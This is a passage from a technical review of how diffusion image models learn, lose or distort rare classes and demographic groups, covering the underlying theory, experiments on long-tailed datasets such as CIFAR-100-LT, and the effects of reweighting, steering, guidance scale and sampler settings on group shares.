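Adding noise solves this by making the groups overlap. In the two-point example, when the noise variance is 0.04, the best guess of the original point from a noisy value of +1 is +1.00, whether the minority share is 5% or 50%. When the variance is 4, the best guess is −0.84 for a share of 5% and +0.24 for a share of 50%. The network therefore has to learn the shares from heavily noised images, and the bias that Um and colleagues identified is how it stores them. If its guesses in heavy noise gave the two groups equal weight, the sampler would draw the minority half the time.

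Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turn this into a guarantee. They define a sensitivity index L, which measures how much the score error, averaged over all noise levels, grows when someone changes a group's share. By its definition,

(error in the share)² ≤ score error / L

For data made of two equally shaped Gaussian clouds, they prove that L cannot be too small, however many dimensions the data have. In one numerical case, the squared error in the share was at most roughly three times the score error. So a well-trained model should get the shares about right. But the bound limits the error in percentage points, and a one-point error that hardly matters for a group with a 40% share could erase a group with a 1% share. The training error must be much smaller for the guarantee to be useful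 for rare groups.

The guarantee also depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much time the process spends at each noise level. Dennehy and colleagues trained models on images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. With an ordinary schedule, the share of ones in the outputs had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule they designed to pass quickly through the informative noise levels, the relative error was 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked just as good, so someone inspecting individual images would miss this kind of error. In a further test, they used an exact score to rule out learning errors, and coarse steps again produced the wrong shares while preserving the shape of each group.

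How much noise it takes to merge the groups depends on the data. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out that a model can misjudge the groups' proportions even at intermediate noise levels if the groups are still separate at those levels.

### When a rare class becomes recognisable

Different features become recognisable at different points in the generation process. In Khilar's experiments, whether an image would show a vehicle or an animal became fixed earlier than which animal it would show, at about twice the noise level. Rarity can also make a class become recognisable later.

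Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, calculated the delay for a simplified model. Their diffusion time t runs from large values (pure noise) down to zero (a clean image), and at time t the clean image has a weight of e⁻ᵗ in the mixture. N is the dimension of the data, such as the number of pixels, and not the number of images. They look for the point at which a class's average image stands out from the noise in what the network has to learn. The strength of that signal is proportional to the squared weight of the clean image, the dimension and the class's share, so a class becomes inferable when

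e⁻²ᵗ · N · share ≈ 1

Solving for t gives ½ log(N · share), up to a constant that the theory does not fix. When the imbalance is mild, the share changes t by only a constant, and all classes become inferable at about ½ log N. A class whose share is as small as N⁻ᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, has to wait until

t = (1 − a)/2 · log N

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has N = 10,000. A common class becomes inferable at about t = 4.6, when the clean image has a weight of 0.01. A class with 1% of the data has a share of N^(−½), so a = ½, and it does not become inferable until about t = 2.3, when the weight has risen to 0.1. The picture still looks like static to a human viewer at both points. These values are a guide to the order of events, not to the actual step in a real sampler, because the theory is exact only as N grows without limit. The division into mild and strong imbalance also has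 no sharp meaning for a single dataset, which has only one N.

Appearing late in the sampling process does not in itself reduce a class's share of the samples. Khilar analyzed an exact mixture in which one class made up 75% of the data. As the noise fell, the distribution's single peak became the common class, and a separate peak for the rare class appeared only later. An exact sampler would still draw the rare class 25% of the time. But the delay gives the network a shorter stretch of the process in which to generate the rare class accurately, which probably leaves less room for error.

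### Which classes a network learns first

A network can fail on a class because training ended too soon, or because it went on so long that the network began to copy its training images. Nicoletti and colleagues found that networks learn and memorise different classes at different times, depending mainly on each class's variance, which is how much its images differ from one another. The networks learned and memorised high-variance classes sooner. A class's share of the data mattered less, as did the distance of its average image from the centre of the data, although a strong imbalance in class sizes could reverse the order.

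A model could therefore learn a varied minority before a uniform majority. It can also memorise one class while another is still poorly learned, so no single stopping point is right for both.

When a class has fewer examples, the network takes longer to learn the class's general features but less time to memorise the examples. Nicoletti and colleagues conclude that changing the classes' shares of the training data to close the gap in learning widens the gap in memorisation. A model that memorised its examples of a rare medical condition might generate the condition at the right frequency but produce only near-copies of a few patients' scans. These copies would add nothing to a classifier's training data and could compromise those patients' privacy.

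They derived these results for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer, and for data made up of round Gaussian clouds, mostly two. To check the theory on an ordinary diffusion model, they used Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the least varied class, with each of the nine other classes, and sneakers made up 25%, 50% or 75% of 8,000 images. They counted an output as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They plot full curves for two pairs, sneakers with bags and sneakers with coats, and in both the model memorised the more varied class first. Across the nine pairs, the lag between the two classes tended to be longer when the class paired with sneakers had a higher variance.

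That supports the claim about variance, but the experiment measured memorisation, not how often each class appeared. It also did not test the strong imbalance that the theory associates with late inference, because its rarest class made up a quarter of the data.

### Learning one mode after another

Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, give a more direct reason why a model might leave out a rare group. They studied flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that trains a network to learn the velocity that carries noise to data. In their simplest case, with a two-layer linear network and modes that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data, the network learned the modes one at a time, starting with the largest. The loss stayed flat for long stretches between drops.

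In this linear theory, the time needed to learn a mode is proportional to 1/share, provided the modes lie far apart compared with their spread. The 9% mode therefore takes 10 times as long as the 90% mode, and the 1% mode takes 90 times as long. If the largest mode takes 1,000 training steps and the developer stops after 50,000, the model will have learned the two larger modes but not the third. The loss curve may have been flat for a long time by then, so the developer could reasonably believe training had finished.

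The network also learned each mode in two stages. After the first stage, outputs that should have reached the mode landed between it and their starting points. If training stopped there, the model would render the rare feature badly instead of omitting it.

The omission is temporary, since further training would eventually add the last mode. Brandon and colleagues contrast this with training on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, where a model could reach a state that permanently lacked some modes, even when all modes were equally common. Flow matching had no such states in the linear case.

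Rarity slowed learning less in a nonlinear network than the linear theory predicts. Brandon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three clusters of points in a plane and varied the smallest cluster's share from 4% to 16%. Learning time was proportional to 1/share^0.72, so the smallest cluster took about 2.7 times as long to learn at 4% as at 16%, while the linear theory predicts 4 times as long. If the same law held down to a share of 0.05%, like that of the turbans in the earlier headgear example, learning would take about 23 times as long as at 4%, but the experiment did not test shares that small.

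They also counted the smallest cluster as learned once a single generated point landed near it. The power law therefore describes how long a model takes to produce the rare feature at all. The time it takes to produce the feature at the right frequency could follow a different law.

A second experiment, on two classes of handwritten digits, gave a similar exponent of 0.749. The researchers simulated rarity by reducing one digit's weight in the loss, to as little as 10%. This has the same average effect as making the digit rarer, but the network still trains on all its examples, whereas a real minority feature has few. Most of the theory likewise assumes unlimited data, so it excludes the memorisation that Nicoletti and colleagues studied.

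If both accounts hold for large models, a developer has to choose between a short training run that may leave out the rarest features and a long one that may start to copy the few examples that exist. But both accounts are based on small networks and artificial data, and neither includes text prompts or guidance. Experiments are needed to test whether full-sized networks trained on long-tailed image sets behave this way.

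### What reweighting can and cannot change

Suppose that a trained model does have the wrong shares, or the right shares for the data but not for the developer's purpose. Rejection sampling changes how often the model's outputs from each group get through. Write π(g) for the share of group g in the model's outputs and p(x | g) for the distribution of images within the group. The model's overall distribution is then

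p(x) = Σ π(g) · p(x | g)

Reweighting multiplies the probability of every image by a factor r(g) that depends only on its group:

q(x) = Σ r(g) · π(g) · p(x | g) / Σ r(g) · π(g)

To reach a target share τ(g), the developer sets the factor r(g) = τ(g)/π(g). Any set of targets is possible as long as the model sometimes draws each group. If π(g) is zero, no factor can help. A real network may never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can still make the correction impractical. If a feature appears once in a million outputs, raising it to half of the outputs by discarding images takes, on average, 500,000 draws for every image kept.

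Less extreme cases need a manageable number of draws. If a group has a 2% share and the target is 50%, 100 draws include 2 images of the group on average. The developer keeps those 2 and 2 of the other 98, or one image in every 25 drawn. In general, the number of draws per image kept is the largest ratio of target share to current share for any group. Raising the same group to 10% would take only 5 draws per image kept.

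The correction does not change p(x | g). If 10% of the women that a model draws are Black, 10% will still be Black after a correction that balances gender. If the model has memorised a handful of images of a rare group, the correction will produce more copies of them. The correction will also change the overall share of an untargeted attribute if that attribute is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 90% of a model's doctors are men, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women wear glasses. Balancing gender lowers the share of doctors with glasses from 28% to 20%.

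All of this assumes that the developer knows each image's group, and rejection sampling is exact only if the group labels are correct. Label errors distort its results most for the rarest groups because, as the earlier example of miscounting showed, many of the images that a classifier assigns to a rare group belong elsewhere. If a group makes up 2% of the images and the developer balances the labels of a classifier that is right 95% of the time, half of the resulting images will be labeled as that group, but only about 14% will belong to it.

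Reweighting is enough only if wrong class shares are the model's only fault. Khilar tested this by reweighting the real data to match the model's class shares, then comparing how the real data and the model's output divided into classes as the noise fell. For EDM, the match was almost as close as that between two halves of the real data, so wrong shares explained nearly all of its error. DDPM's classes still separated at a noise level about 20% too low after the adjustment, which suggests that something was wrong within the classes too. The test uses a classifier that identifies only classes, so it cannot detect faults in texture or style, which EDM may still have.

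### How steering differs from reweighting

Steering changes the path of each image during generation, which avoids discarding finished outputs. In principle it can do exactly what reweighting does. The sampler adds to the score the term

∇ log Σ r(g) · P(g | xₜ)

where P(g | xₜ) is the probability that the noisy image will end in group g. In the two-point example, raising the minority from 5% to 50% requires factors of 10 for the minority and 0.53 for the majority. They raise the minority's probability at the noisy value +1 from 8% to 62%, and the best guess there moves from −0.84 to +0.24. That is the guess of a denoiser trained on balanced data, so the steered sampler behaves as if the training set had been balanced, at no cost in wasted draws.

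P(g | xₜ) has to be right at every noise level, which is difficult. Khilar computed it with a classifier, assuming that EDM's images were correct within each class, and steered the sampler toward the data's class shares. The first attempt removed about half of the imbalance, and he attributes the rest to the classifier's mistakes. A second round, aimed beyond the target to compensate, brought the average error down from 13% to 5%, which is what chance alone would produce with 2,500 images. But these errors were measured with the same classifier that steered the sampler. With an independent classifier, the measured error fell from 12% to 7%, so some imbalance probably remained. A standard measure of image quality did not change. The test also involved only small corrections to common classes of objects, which is much easier than raising a rare group from 2% to 50%.

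The effect of the correction also depends on when it is applied. If it acts only in heavy noise, most images could still end in any class, so the correction term barely separates one image from another, and the uncorrected steps that follow undo part of the effect. If it acts only near the end, it can only choose among the classes still possible for each image; an image that has already become an animal cannot turn into a truck. Khilar shows mathematically that each half achieves part of the correction and that the full effect needs both. Correcting only at the start may be a particular problem for a rare class that becomes inferable late, because the network cannot yet recognise the class.

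Most guidance does not use the exact term. Under the classifier guidance described earlier, an image's weight depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the image's group. Suppose a developer steers toward "woman", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to an image of a woman with long hair and 0.5 to one of a woman with short hair. At w = 3, steering favours the first image over the second by a factor of 6.9 (1.9³), whereas reweighting with correct labels would treat them equally. Both methods raise women's share of the outputs, but steering also produces fewer women with short hair. Um and colleagues note that a larger guidance scale often makes images more typical of their class and less diverse. Kim and colleagues prove a theorem about keeping group shares fair as the scale changes, but equal shares would not restore the variety within a group.

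A sampler that steers toward improbable images might produce variety within a group that ordinary sampling rarely shows, which reweighting by group cannot do. It might also push an image into regions with almost no training examples, where the output depends on how the network extrapolates. The result could be a plausible face in an unusual hat or a badly distorted face, so tests of steering methods have to examine the images within each group as well as count them.

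## Experiments that train models on unbalanced data

To find out how the rarity of a class affects a diffusion model, researchers take a balanced set of labelled images, delete most of the images in some classes, and train a model on the rest. They know exactly what the training data contain, whereas outside auditors of commercial systems usually do not. They then generate the same number of images of every class with the model and compare the results with a balanced set of real images.

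The usual starting points are CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 500 in each of 100. The unbalanced versions carry the suffix LT, for "long-tailed". Number the classes from 0 to C − 1. The number of images left in class i is

nᵢ = N · ρ^(i/(C − 1))

where N is the size of the most common class and ρ is the ratio of the rarest class to the most common. When ρ is 0.01, each class in CIFAR-10-LT has about 60% as many images as the one before it, from 5,000 airplanes down to 50 trucks. CIFAR-100-LT runs from 500 images down to 5. ImageNet-LT does something similar with a thousand classes of larger photographs.

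Each request names a class, so these tests measure how good a model's images of trucks are, not how often it would draw trucks if nobody asked for one. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A separate network turns real and generated images into lists of features, and FID is the distance between the two sets, based on their averages and spread, so lower is better. *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (2025), which uses the same design, warns that FID can be biased when there are few images, and adds precision and recall for each class.

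Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, trained the same kind of model on balanced and unbalanced data. On CIFAR-100, the unbalanced data raised the overall FID from 5.2 to 7.0 and nearly doubled it for the rarest classes, from 9.0 to 17.5. Even the balanced model had a higher FID on those classes than overall, although they weren't rare in its training data. Comparing rare with common classes in a single model therefore exaggerates the effect of rarity, so it is better to compare the same classes across two models.

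In *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on face data with far more women than men. With 100 women for every man, FID was 7.1 for women and 16.4 for men. With 50 women for every man, it was 7.3 and 14.8. Men did badly because the researchers had removed them from the data, so a model can draw a group badly even if that group isn't disadvantaged in society. On CIFAR-10-LT, however, the classes of medium frequency had a higher FID (19.7) than the rarest ones (15.9), probably because some classes are harder to draw.

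### Borrowed features

Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORAL*, looked for the cause inside the network. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers at its middle layer and then expands it. The researchers passed real images through trained networks and plotted the numbers from that layer in two dimensions. After balanced training, the classes formed moderately separate clusters. After training on CIFAR-10-LT, the clusters of rare classes lay inside those of common ones.

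They argue that this overlap causes feature borrowing, in which images of a rare class take on features of common classes. Similarly, in the toy experiment in *Imbalance in Balance*, the rare-class outputs that drifted moved toward the common class. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Class-frequency Guided Noise Schedule for Diffusion Models*, also argue that common classes dominate the score and draw most points toward themselves. They propose adding more noise to rare classes during training.

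A rare class has both a small share of the data and few images. To separate the effects of these, Rodriguez and colleagues trained models on balanced versions of CIFAR-10 with 5,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 images per class. With fewer images per class, the clusters broke up into scattered points, but the classes did not overlap as they had when the data was unbalanced. With 50 images per class, the model produced near-identical copies of its training images, some of them mirrored. The researchers conclude that a small share of the data causes classes to overlap, while a small number of images causes memorisation.

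The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly visual, and maps of this kind distort distances. The training sets also differed in size. CIFAR-10-LT has 12,406 images, while the balanced sets ranged from 500 to 50,000. A cleaner test would keep the 50 truck images and vary only the number of other images.

Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to how a network divides its parameters between classes. They trained a model on CIFAR-100-LT and found similar training losses for rare and common classes. When they set the smallest 10% of the parameters to zero, the loss rose proportionally more for rare classes. They infer that the important parameters had come to represent common classes, leaving rare classes dependent on weak ones. The similar training losses don't show that the model learned rare classes as well as common ones, because a model that had memorised five training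 images would also have a low loss on those images.

They also derive how often the common class dominates training in a simplified case with two classes. The expected fraction of the network's parameter matrices whose updates mainly follow the common class is

Φ(k · (2a − 1) · √N)

Here a is the common class's share, N is now the total number of training images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor k is larger when the two classes pull the parameters in more different directions, so a rare class loses less if it resembles the common one. If k√N is 2, the common class dominates 66% of the matrices when its share is 60%, and 97.5% when its share is 99%. The derivation assumes that images of both classes pull equally hard on average, which may not stay true during training.

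### Copied images

In CIFAR-100-LT, the class "worm" has five training images. Chen and colleagues generated worms with an ordinary diffusion model and mapped them alongside those five images and the real worms from the full dataset. Most of the generated worms clustered around the five training images. The researchers also searched 1,000 generated images for the 10 nearest neighbours of a training image. For one worm, the neighbours repeatedly showed the same vertical worm.

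The nearest neighbours are the most likely copies in any batch, so they don't show what fraction of the outputs were copies. The map is better evidence of that fraction, although it doesn't give a percentage either.

Copying also occurred in a class that was not among the rarest. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the guidance scale was raised for a CIFAR-100-LT class of medium frequency, the generated images became very realistic but matched a training image almost exactly.

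### Repairs that share information between classes

Qin and colleagues began this line of research on diffusion models, and they first tried showing the network every class equally often. On CIFAR-100-LT, this worsened both FID, which rose from 7.4 to 10.5, and recall, which fell from 0.52 to 0.49. Resampling repeats the same five worm images a hundred times as often without adding new ones, and Chen and colleagues note that it makes a network fit the few images of a rare class even more closely.

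Their own method, class balancing, adds a penalty to training:

1. Add noise to a training image and have the network predict the noise using the image's own label, as usual.
2. Pick another label at random and have the network predict the noise in the same image using that label.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the two predictions, more heavily when the image is noisier.

The penalty lets rare classes use what the network has learned from common ones. To stop the network from ignoring labels, which would make the penalty zero, the method holds one prediction fixed while it adjusts the other. FID on CIFAR-100-LT improved from 7.4 to 6.3 and recall, which measures variety, rose to 0.57, with the largest gains in the rare classes. When Qin and colleagues drew the second label equally from all classes, recall reached 0.64, but the images scored lower than the ordinary model's on a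 measure of how recognisable they are.

Later teams found smaller or less reliable benefits. On CIFAR-100-LT, class balancing lowered FID by 1.12 in the original paper, 1.68 in Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, 0.45 in Chen and colleagues' and 0.11 in Hong and colleagues'. On two larger datasets with thousands of classes in all, Hong and colleagues found it worse than ordinary training. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty pushes the model toward similar images for different labels. Class balancing can therefore cause feature borrowing itself. In their tests, tulips came out small, against large areas of grass borrowed from common animal classes, and requests for one hair colour often returned another.

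The method in *Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shares information more selectively. For each noisy training image, it picks another image from the same batch that could plausibly have produced it. If that image's class is at least as common as the original's, the network learns to denoise toward that image instead of the original. Rodriguez and colleagues report that tulips generated this way looked like other flowers.

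### Repairs that separate images or reserve capacity

CORAL is meant to undo the overlap directly. It adds a small layer to the middle of the U-Net and a penalty that pulls images of the same class together there and pushes different classes apart. The penalty is strongest when there is little noise and the classes are recognisable. On CIFAR-100-LT, FID fell from 7.7 to 5.4 and recall rose from 0.50 to 0.59. On a set of portraits sorted by hair colour, in which the most common class was nearly 15 times as large as the rarest, FID fell from 10.3 to 8.1 and recall rose from 0.52 to 0.59.

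However, CORAL also helped when the data were balanced. It lowered FID by 27% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on CIFAR-100-LT, and by 14% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-LT. Much of its benefit may therefore have little to do with rarity. The results for individual classes are more informative. In a version of CIFAR-10-LT with only five trucks, CORAL's FID for trucks was about 12% lower than ordinary training's, while class balancing and oriented calibration both did worse than ordinary training.

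Chen and colleagues object that pulling a class's images together does not increase variety within the class. When the network runs without labels, their method pushes apart the inner-layer representations of all images in a batch, regardless of class. A second penalty makes the predictions with and without a label more similar, mainly at high noise levels, so that rare classes can share the early steps with common ones. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because Khilar found that broad features form at higher noise levels than fine ones. A model could therefore share the outline of an animal across classes early and separate the species later.

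On ImageNet-LT, their method lowered FID from 33.9 to 22.5 for the rarest classes and from 19.9 to 15.1 overall. But they also showed the network rare classes more often, and this resampling alone lowered overall FID to 16.7, about two-thirds of the improvement. Resampling had failed on CIFAR-100-LT. The images looked better but covered less of the real variety. Resampling alone reduced recall from 18.6% to 16.6%, and the full method raised it only to 17.3%. Training was also about 1.3 times slower.

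Hong and colleagues reserve part of the network for rare classes. They split each parameter matrix W they modify into two:

W = Wᵍ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so their product can hold only limited information. A penalty makes the network's predictions with and without BA agree for common classes and differ for rare ones. This forces BA to store what the network learns about rare classes. After training, the developer adds BA to the main weights, so generating an image takes no extra time. Removing BA from a trained model raised FID from 18.7 to 29.4 for the rarest third of classes but barely changed it for the most common third.

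In the experiment with 100 women per man, this method lowered FID from 16.4 to 12.8 for men and from 7.1 to 6.8 for women. It builds on oriented calibration, which alone lowered the men's FID to 14.0.

The table compares FID for the most common and the rarest classes, with roughly a third of the classes in each group. Hong and colleagues measured the figures for CIFAR-100-LT, and Chen and colleagues measured those for TinyImageNet-LT, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Figures from the two datasets are not comparable.

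| Training method | CIFAR-100-LT, common | CIFAR-100-LT, rare | TinyImageNet-LT, common | TinyImageNet-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| Class balancing | 12.6 | 20.7 | 24.1 | 48.1 |
| Oriented calibration | 11.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 39.7 |
| Reserved capacity (Hong) | 11.7 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrastive alignment (Chen) | not tested | not tested | 21.3 | 30.4 |

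The two newest methods improved results on rare classes without worsening them on common ones, but neither closed the gap. A model trained on the full TinyImageNet scored 25.6 on the classes that were rare in the unbalanced version.

### What a correction of shares leaves in place

In all these tests, the researchers requested equal numbers of images from every class. The rare classes still came out worse, so correcting their shares would not have helped. Worms make up about 0.05% of CIFAR-100-LT, so 10,000 images drawn in proportion to the data would include about five. Raising their share to 1% would produce about 100 worms, enough to pass an audit that only counted them, but most would closely resemble the same five training photographs.

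Features borrowed from other classes cause a different problem, because filtering them out with rejection sampling can reduce variety. If some generated tulips look like other flowers, a classifier may reject them, leaving the most recognisable tulips. This removes some bad images, but probably some unusual good ones too. For a social group, the same process could leave a narrow, stereotyped set of faces.

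A sampler that searches for unusual images might find worms between the copies, but probably few beyond them. Even after Chen and colleagues changed the training, the generated worms mostly fell between the five originals, while the real worms in the full dataset varied more.

### From trucks to people

Most of the classes in these experiments are objects and animals, and each image belongs to exactly one class. People belong to several groups at once, and a woman in a turban shares most of her features with women who don't wear one. Hong and colleagues' formula implies that this similarity should help a rare group, because the group benefits from what the network learns about everyone else. The similarity could also make borrowed features harder to notice, since a truck with wings is obviously wrong but a face that has taken on the majority's features may look normal. FID computed over a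 whole group would detect only part of this change, and none of these measures shows whether members of the group would recognise themselves.

The datasets are also tiny. In a collection of a billion images, a feature found in 0.05% of them appears 500,000 times. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the two causes, a model trained on that collection would be unlikely to copy its examples of the feature, but could still blend them with common ones. The worm experiment is therefore a better guide to models trained by a hospital with a handful of scans of a rare disease than to commercial image generators.

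Hong and colleagues ran the test closest to a commercial system. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings in ten styles, with 100 times as many examples of the most common style as of the rarest. Their method lowered FID from 27.1 to 22.8 and raised recall from 0.39 to 0.44, which suggests that imbalance can still matter when a large model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. But they controlled only the fine-tuning data, so the experiment can't show how imbalance in the original training data affected the model. It also dealt with painting styles rather than the demographic balance that other researchers seek when they fine-tune text-to-image models.

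## Experiments that change only the sampling settings

Experiments on unbalanced data train a new network for each comparison. Other researchers take one trained model, keep its weights fixed and change only how they draw images from it. If women's share of the lawyers it generates rises from 1% to 5% between two settings, either the sampler drew different images or the classifier that counts the women made different mistakes. Because what the network learned is the same at every setting, these experiments give direct evidence on whether a sampling correction removes a bias or only changes how much of it shows.

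### How guidance changes a group's share

Recall that guidance aims at a target distribution proportional to p(x) · f(x)ʷ, where p(x) describes the unprompted images and f(x) measures how well an image matches the prompt (ideally, it is p(y | x)). If group a makes up a share π(a) of the unprompted images, its share of the target is proportional to

π(a) · E[f(x)ʷ | a]

where E[· | a] is the average over the group's images.

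Suppose men and women each make up half of the unprompted images, and f is 0.6 for every image of a man and 0.4 for every image of a woman. At w = 1, men's share is 60%. At w = 5, each image of a man counts 7.6 times as much as each image of a woman (1.5⁵), so men's share rises to 88%, and at w = 10 it reaches 98%. By Bayes' rule, the target at w = 1 is the distribution that the model learned for the prompt, so the model learned a share of 60% and guidance caused the increase above that.

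Guidance can favour the minority. Bayes' rule implies that f is higher for a group if the prompt raises that group's share above its unprompted level. Suppose women make up 61% of the unprompted images and 55% of the images for "accountant" at w = 1. Women are the majority in both cases, but the prompt lowers their share, so f is higher for men. If f is constant within each group, women's share falls to 31% at w = 5.

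An actual sampler only approximates this target. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that guidance matches it only under an idealised reading. An exact sampler would use the average of fʷ over all the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one. Guidance instead uses the average of f and multiplies the resulting push by w. In the 0.6-to-0.4 example at w = 5, if a noisy image is equally likely to become a man or a woman, guidance pushes it toward "man" about 30% harder than an exact sampler would. If the image is almost certain to become a woman, guidance pushes less than half as hard as the exact sampler would. These errors partly offset each other, but they are not guaranteed to cancel.

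The formula can also badly mispredict the size of the change. Eunji Kim, Siwon Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, cite an estimate that women make up 15% of the CEOs in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found that women made up 3% of the CEOs in 1,000 images from version 1.5. If half of the unprompted images show women and f is constant within each group, the formula predicts that a learned share of 15% would shrink to less than 1 in 10,000 at their guidance scale. It gives 3% only if the model's learned share for this prompt is well over a third. It is more likely that f varies within each group. At a high guidance scale, the best-matching images dominate each group's average, and some pictures of women may match "CEO" almost as well as any picture of a man.

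### Guidance, steps and added noise

Roos and colleagues tested several sampling settings on models trained on data with a known skew. In Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most zeros appear on a red background and most ones on green. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They also tested an existing model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They measured bias as the fraction of outputs that follow the usual pattern, such as zeros on red or male lawyers. By this measure, zeros on green and female lawyers both have minority features, but only the lawyers' gender marks a social group.

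Raising the guidance scale generally raised this fraction. The outputs followed the pattern less often than the training data with a low scale and few steps, and more often with a high scale. But in a model trained on all ten digits, strong guidance affected some digits differently. Nines were usually grey, yet the strongly guided samples contained no grey nines. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes outputs away from the average unprompted image, and that grey is the average of all the colours. This suggests that guidance can erase a majority feature, though the evidence is a page of sample images rather than a count.

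The results for faces are harder to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the skew in the training data. The share of BFFHQ images that follow the pattern is 95% in the text and one caption, but 99.5% in two other captions. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) and *REST* (2023) both put the exceptions in the standard version at 0.5%, which matches the higher figure. Roos and colleagues may have used two versions. A model whose outputs follow the pattern 97% of the time would amplify a skew of 95% but reduce a skew of 99.5%.

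The number of sampling steps also changed the shares. In one experiment with digits, the fraction with the usual colour ranged from 46% to 74% as the number of steps increased, although the digits looked about equally good at nearly every setting. For Stable Diffusion, men's share of the lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. Women's share therefore fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, a drop of about three-quarters. A measure of image quality stopped improving early, while the skew continued to grow.

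Chance doesn't explain the drop. The 250-step setting had only 673 usable images, but even there a measured share of 1.3% would have a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.5%. Classification errors are a more serious concern. The researchers asked a vision-language model whether each person was male, and images made in six steps are rougher than those made in 250. If the model mistook 2% more of the men for women in the rougher images, that would account for half of the difference. Its gender labels remained reliable when the researchers added noise to real face photographs, but they report no such test on images of lawyers generated in a few steps.

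### Why fewer steps or less noise might help

Roos and colleagues suggest that when a sampler takes few steps, early numerical errors push images toward rarer outcomes, and later steps repair the image quality without restoring the usual feature. In their own results, however, the number of steps made almost no difference to the colours of the digits when the sampler added no fresh noise, even though large steps cause numerical errors in that case too. Numerical error therefore can't be the whole explanation for the digits. It may explain the lawyers, because Stable Diffusion showed the effect without fresh noise.

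Adding more fresh noise made the usual colours more common. The researchers had expected the noise to help by letting the sampler explore more widely. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to an image lead to the majority feature, so a random jump will probably land on one of those paths.

That can't be the full reason, because an exact sampler makes the same jumps without losing any minority images. In the earlier example with 10,000 points, about 445 crossed in each direction. Fresh noise can change the shares only if the network or the step size introduces an error that makes these crossings unequal. Khilar's comparison of samplers, described earlier, shows that such errors occur.

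The timing of the noise also mattered. Noise had almost no effect on the colour shares when the sampler added it at the very start, before the background colour was settled, or at the very end, when only details remained. Roos and colleagues could guess the final colour of most digits while the images were still very noisy. They caution that this may be specific to the digits, where the background is the first feature to appear.

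### Which setting shows what the model learned

If the same network produces 5% women at one setting and 1% at another, it is unclear which figure describes the model. Roos and colleagues argue for the figure from a very large number of steps, because this solves the denoising equations almost exactly. On that view, the few-step sampler draws more female lawyers because its errors happen to favour women. They see an opportunity for easy corrections here, but acknowledge that changing the settings reduces the bias without eliminating it. There is also no guarantee that the same errors would favour the minority for another prompt or model.

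Using many steps doesn't settle which guidance scale to use. For that, Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues, whose method is called StayFair, split the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target share)

They call the first part guidance bias and the second part model bias. For an ordinary model, the natural reference is w = 1, where guidance adds nothing. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model produces 30% women at w = 1 and 12% at w = 5. Its model bias is −20 points, its guidance bias at w = 5 is −18 points, and its total bias is −38 points.

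To separate training error from the error added by sampling, the researchers trained a diffusion model on digits coloured red or green in known proportions. The share of red rose evenly from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the model's shares were within about 2 points of those in the training data, so the network had learned them nearly correctly. The gap widened as the scale rose, with about two-thirds of the increase occurring between the two lowest scales. Tests that start at a moderately high scale therefore miss most of the effect.

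This is good evidence that guidance can amplify a skew that a network has learned accurately. It doesn't show that networks learn rare features accurately, because the rarer colour still made up at least 20% of every digit's images. An error of 2 percentage points would matter far more for a group that makes up 1% of the images.

The researchers also guided the same diffusion model with two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and one on a colour-reversed version. Raising the guidance scale shifted the colours further in opposite directions. Since the generator was the same in both cases, the direction must have come from the classifier.

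### How StayFair changes the guidance

Raising w can change the groups' shares even if f has the same average in each group. Suppose f is 0.5 for every man, while it is 0.9 for half of the women and 0.1 for the other half. The averages are equal, so two groups of equal size remain equal at w = 1. At w = 5, the women with f = 0.9 dominate, and women's share rises to 90%.

StayFair therefore requires f to have the same distribution in every group at every noise level. The average of fʷ is then the same for every group at any w, so each group's share of the target distribution doesn't change. For the images a sampler actually draws, the researchers proved the same result only in a simplified case with Gaussian data and a guidance function of a particular form.

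With classifier guidance, f is a separate network, so the developer can train it to approximately meet the condition. StayFair does this by penalizing differences between the groups' distributions of f, without changing the diffusion model.

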